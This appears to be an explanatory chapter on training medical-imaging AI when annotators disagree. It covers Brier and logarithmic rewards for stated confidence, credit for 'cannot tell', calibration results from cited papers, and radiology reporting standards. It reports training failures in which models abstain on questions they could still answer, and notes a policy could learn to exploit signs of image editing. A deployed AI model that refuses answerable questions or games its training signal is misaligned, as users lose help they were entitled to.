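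When readers disagree about where a threshold lies, adding more readers only measures more exactly how opinion divides. A definition of the threshold can settle the dispute, preferably with example images of mild, moderate and severe cases. Readers can also record a grade or a measurement, such as the width of the heart relative to the chest, instead of "present" or "absent". If a hospital later moves the threshold, the developer can recompute the labels from these records without paying for new readings.

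When a cloudy patch could be infection or oedema, the useful evidence comes from outside the image, such as blood tests, another scan or the patient's response to treatment. If none of these is available, the label can list both possibilities. Correcting an error that annotators share requires a different view, such as CT for a radiograph, a second camera for a robot, or the saved file for a recording of computer use.

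### Rewarding a stated probability

If a dispute remains after all of this, the developer can reward the policy for stating a probability instead of choosing a side. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". A lower score is better.

Suppose two of five readers see a nodule, and a program scores the policy against one of the five answers, drawn at random. If the policy states a probability $p$, its expected loss is

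$$L(p) = 0.4(1-p)^2 + 0.6p^2 = 0.24 + (p-0.4)^2$$

Answering 0.4 gives the lowest loss, 0.24, compared with 0.40 for answering 0 and 0.60 for answering 1. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if the true probability gets the best expected score. Some rules that look sensible aren't proper. If the loss were the absolute difference instead of the squared difference, answering 0 would give a loss of 0.40 and answering 0.4 a loss of 0.48, so the policy would learn to give the majority's answer.

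This works only if the developer computes the reward from the votes. If the developer stores only the majority's "no nodule", a model that answers 0 has no loss.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, extended the idea to policies that give an answer and a confidence $c$ in it. Their reward is

$$R = a - (c - a)^2$$

where $a$ is 1 if the answer matches the stored one and 0 otherwise. If an answer has a probability $p$ of matching, the best confidence to state is $p$, and the expected reward is then $p^2$. For the disputed nodule, "no nodule" with a confidence of 0.6 earns 0.36 on average and "nodule" with a confidence of 0.4 earns 0.16. The policy therefore gains by choosing the likelier answer and stating how doubtful it is.

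The logarithmic score is also proper, but its penalty has no upper limit. If it replaced the Brier score in this reward, training would favour answers that are certain to be wrong. An absurd answer with a confidence of 0 would receive exactly 0, while "no nodule" at 0.6 would average about −0.07.

### Training experiments with stated confidence

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on questions about short texts, and removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that many questions had no clear answer. They measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right. Ordinary training with rewards for correct answers gave 63.0% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.37. With the Brier term, accuracy was 62.1% and the error was 0.03. On six other sets of questions, the error was 0.21 with the Brier term and 0.46 after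 ordinary training, so the model's confidence was less reliable outside the task it was trained on.

Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to chest radiographs in *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation*. Their model writes a report and rates its confidence from 0 to 10. They used the logarithmic score but trained only the confidence rating, so the model could not increase its reward by writing a worse report. The target for the rating came from GREEN, which compares the model's report with the one on file. Calibration error fell from 0.64 to 0.11, and the correlation between confidence and the GREEN score rose from 0.14 to 0.43.

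One version rated every sentence. The reports on file supported 42% of all sentences and 56% of those rated 8 or higher. Deleting the sentences rated below 8 would have removed two-thirds of the total, including some correct ones, so the team recommends flagging doubtful sentences for a radiologist instead.

Three raters then judged 50 of the reports. The paper describes the model's confidence as well aligned with clinicians' judgement, but the correlation between that confidence and the average rating was only 0.27. A model trained this way learns how likely its text is to match the report on file. Radiologists often don't mention an enlarged heart, so the model could give low confidence to a sentence reporting one, even when the enlargement is plain.

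Developers can use the same method to train models that judge other models' answers. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a judge to estimate the probability that people would prefer one of two text answers, using a Brier reward and a single vote per pair. The average squared distance between its probabilities and the actual vote shares was 0.076, compared with 0.107 for the untrained judge. Rescaling an untrained judge's probabilities reduced the distance to 0.084, so much of the gain was possible without this training. For the same number of votes, one vote on each of 50,000 pairs worked better than ten votes on each of 5,000, although the training methods also differed. All the votes came from a Gemini model playing different people. Votes simulated this way would be a poor substitute for a panel of radiologists, because they would all depend on one model's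 ability to read the image.

When classification is disputed, a model can list several answers. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for giving three diagnoses, each with a confidence, based on written descriptions of patients. Its lists contained 0.77 correct diagnoses on average, compared with 0.65 for three attempts by a model trained to give one answer. But its first diagnosis was right only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model.

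A reward can also use the vote shares directly. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues for training on them instead of a single label, and *SHALA-LLM* (2026) gives more weight to items on which annotators are more divided. That weighting would be risky where annotators had overlooked something, because training would focus on reproducing their oversights. For medical images, Lionetti and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the evidence for training with uncertain labels had yet to be collected.

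### Credit for "cannot tell"

A simpler scheme gives the policy a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "cannot tell" and $-\lambda$ for a wrong answer. Answering then has a higher expected reward than "cannot tell" only if the probability of being right exceeds $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$.

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used $\lambda = 1$ for factual questions. On one benchmark, an 8-billion-parameter model's wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4% and its right answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. Training without credit for abstaining gave more right answers (60.3%) but twice as many wrong ones (39.5%). The loss of right answers was larger on the hardest questions. Without documents to consult, another model abstained on 91% of them and answered 3.6% correctly, compared with 13.2% after training without the credit.

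With $\lambda = 1$, the threshold is one half. The likelier answer to a yes-or-no question always has at least that chance of being right, so the policy would never gain by saying "cannot tell" about a nodule. For "cannot tell" to score better on average when annotators split three to two, the penalty $\lambda$ would have to exceed 1.5.

Raising the penalty risks making models abstain too often. *KARL* (2026) describes models that abstained so much early in training that every attempt at a question earned the same reward and learning stopped. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate credit for abstaining reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

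Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain how this can happen. If answering everything loses points on average, training lowers the policy's general tendency to answer, even on questions it would get right. As answers become rare, both the reward for a right one and the KL penalty that should pull the policy back have less effect on training. In one test, a model with 1.5 billion parameters took no more than ten training steps to stop answering questions it could still solve.

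GRPO can also cancel the developer's choice of penalty. If seven of eight attempts abstain and one is wrong, the wrong answer gets an advantage of about −2.6 whether the penalty is 1 or 4, because GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards. Che and colleagues recommend that the policy always answer and state its confidence, with a Brier-type reward for the confidence. After training, the developer sets a confidence threshold below which the system shows "cannot tell".

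The training images matter as well. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) criticises tests that use edited images to create unanswerable questions. In one test built from tables with blanked-out cells, a simple classifier spotted the unanswerable items more than 99% of the time without seeing the question. A policy trained on such images could learn to look for signs of editing. The paper's own benchmark therefore uses unedited photographs that lack the evidence needed to answer, and these are closer to a radiograph that can't settle a dispute.

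### Too much hedging, and the wrong target

Rewarding a model for expressing doubt might train it to express doubt about every image. The Brier score discourages this, since on an image that every reader calls clear, an answer of 0.4 gets a penalty of 0.16 and an answer of 0 gets none. But low calibration error alone doesn't rule it out. If every reader sees a nodule in 10% of the images and no reader sees one in the rest, a model that always answers 0.1 has a calibration error of zero but is useless for telling the two groups apart. Developers should also test whether the model's confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

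The exact reward formula affects how much a model hedges. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) places rewards on a spectrum from overconfidence to underconfidence, with a hybrid of the Brier and logarithmic scores towards the underconfident end. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) argues that accuracy and calibration conflict when trained together, and trains them separately. Accuracy fell by less than one point with Damani's reward, which suggests that the conflict can be small. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps that reward and also uses confidence that the model expresses during its reasoning.

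A more serious objection is that a model can match readers' votes perfectly and still be wrong about the patient. Suppose that when two of five readers report a nodule, CT finds one 70% of the time. A policy trained on the votes will answer 0.4 in these cases, which correctly predicts the share of readers who report a nodule but understates the chance that the patient has one.

The Brier score works with either votes or CT results as the target. A developer could therefore train on votes, then use a smaller set of images with CT results to convert a predicted vote share of 0.4 into a 0.7 probability of a nodule. This correction assumes that the patients with CT resemble the others. It can't help detect a nodule that no reader sees, because the model gives that image the same low number as a healthy lung. Without the correction, the display should say that about 40% of radiologists would report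 a nodule, not that the patient has a 40% chance of having one.

### One label or all the votes

The first argument for settling on one label is that a doctor must either order another scan or not, and two identical patients should get the same decision. A three-to-two vote may reflect little more than which five readers the project hired. If one reader notices a fracture and the other four accept it on a second look, storing the original share of 0.2 preserves four mistakes. A written definition also gives the model a clear target, and an auditor can check any single answer against it, but nobody can check a single share such as 0.4. Having to agree can improve the definition, as it did for the retinal specialists, while a project that only stores the votes may never discover that its readers were answering different questions.

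The need to act is also a reason to keep a record of the disagreement, because the best action depends on how likely and how harmful each mistake is. If missing a cancer is nine times as bad as ordering an unnecessary scan, a scan is worthwhile whenever the chance of cancer exceeds 10%. A majority label of "no nodule" would lead a doctor not to order one, even if two of five radiologists saw a nodule. With a probability, each hospital can set its own threshold, and a doctor can tell a doubtful answer from a safe one. Developers who want a majority label can compute it from the individual votes, which they can't recover if they store only the label.

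Which of these arguments is strongest depends on the dispute. If a second look or a definition settles the disagreement, the vote share has little value as a training target, and a single label is better. If careful readers still disagree because the image lacks the evidence, a single label rewards the policy for guessing. In both cases, the developer should store each reader's original answers, because storage costs almost nothing compared with the readings and the panel's label may later prove wrong.

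### What reporting standards ask for

The 2024 CLAIM checklist, by Tejani and colleagues, recommends the term "reference standard" over "gold standard" or "ground truth". It calls for details of the annotators and their disagreements, example images for subjective grades, and enough information for other researchers to reproduce the reference standard. Authors should also explain why they chose that standard over the alternatives, describe its likely errors and biases, and report how they measured each reader's consistency on repeat readings. The checklist encourages authors to share their data, but no item specifically calls for each annotator's labels. Lionetti and colleagues urge dataset creators to release those labels.

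Other guidelines are more specific about procedure. According to *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Radiology*, RIDGE specifies that several experts should take part and that authors should describe how they resolved disagreements. The CAR Framework recommends a consensus of several experts or confirmation from clinical and pathological outcomes. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) sets minimum reporting criteria for studies of how accurately AI diagnoses disease. CLAIM's preferred term matches the language of the older STARD statement.

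Papers often claim to follow these standards without documenting it. The European Society of Radiology's *Self-reporting with checklists in AI research on medical imaging* summarises a review of 118 papers, of which only 12 included a completed CLAIM checklist. Another 70 mentioned following it without providing one. When the reviewers checked the claims item by item, an average of 81% were valid.

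Products already on the market show similar gaps. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* covers 36 approved systems for eye images, seven of which had no published evidence of performance. About half of the 167 datasets used to test accuracy had a single grader or no stated number of graders, so nobody can tell how much their labels depend on who graded the images. Graders typically judged the same image the AI received, and only a few datasets used an eye examination or a larger set of photographs instead. Most studies gave the graders' profession, but many described their experience only in phrases like "trained graders" or "experts".

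Regulators also differ in the evidence they accept. All three eye systems authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had prospective trials at several centres, while several European approvals relied on retrospective data. The FDA was the only regulator in the review that published details of the trials behind its approvals, so for most of the 36 systems, buyers can't use regulators' records to check how disputed labels were settled.
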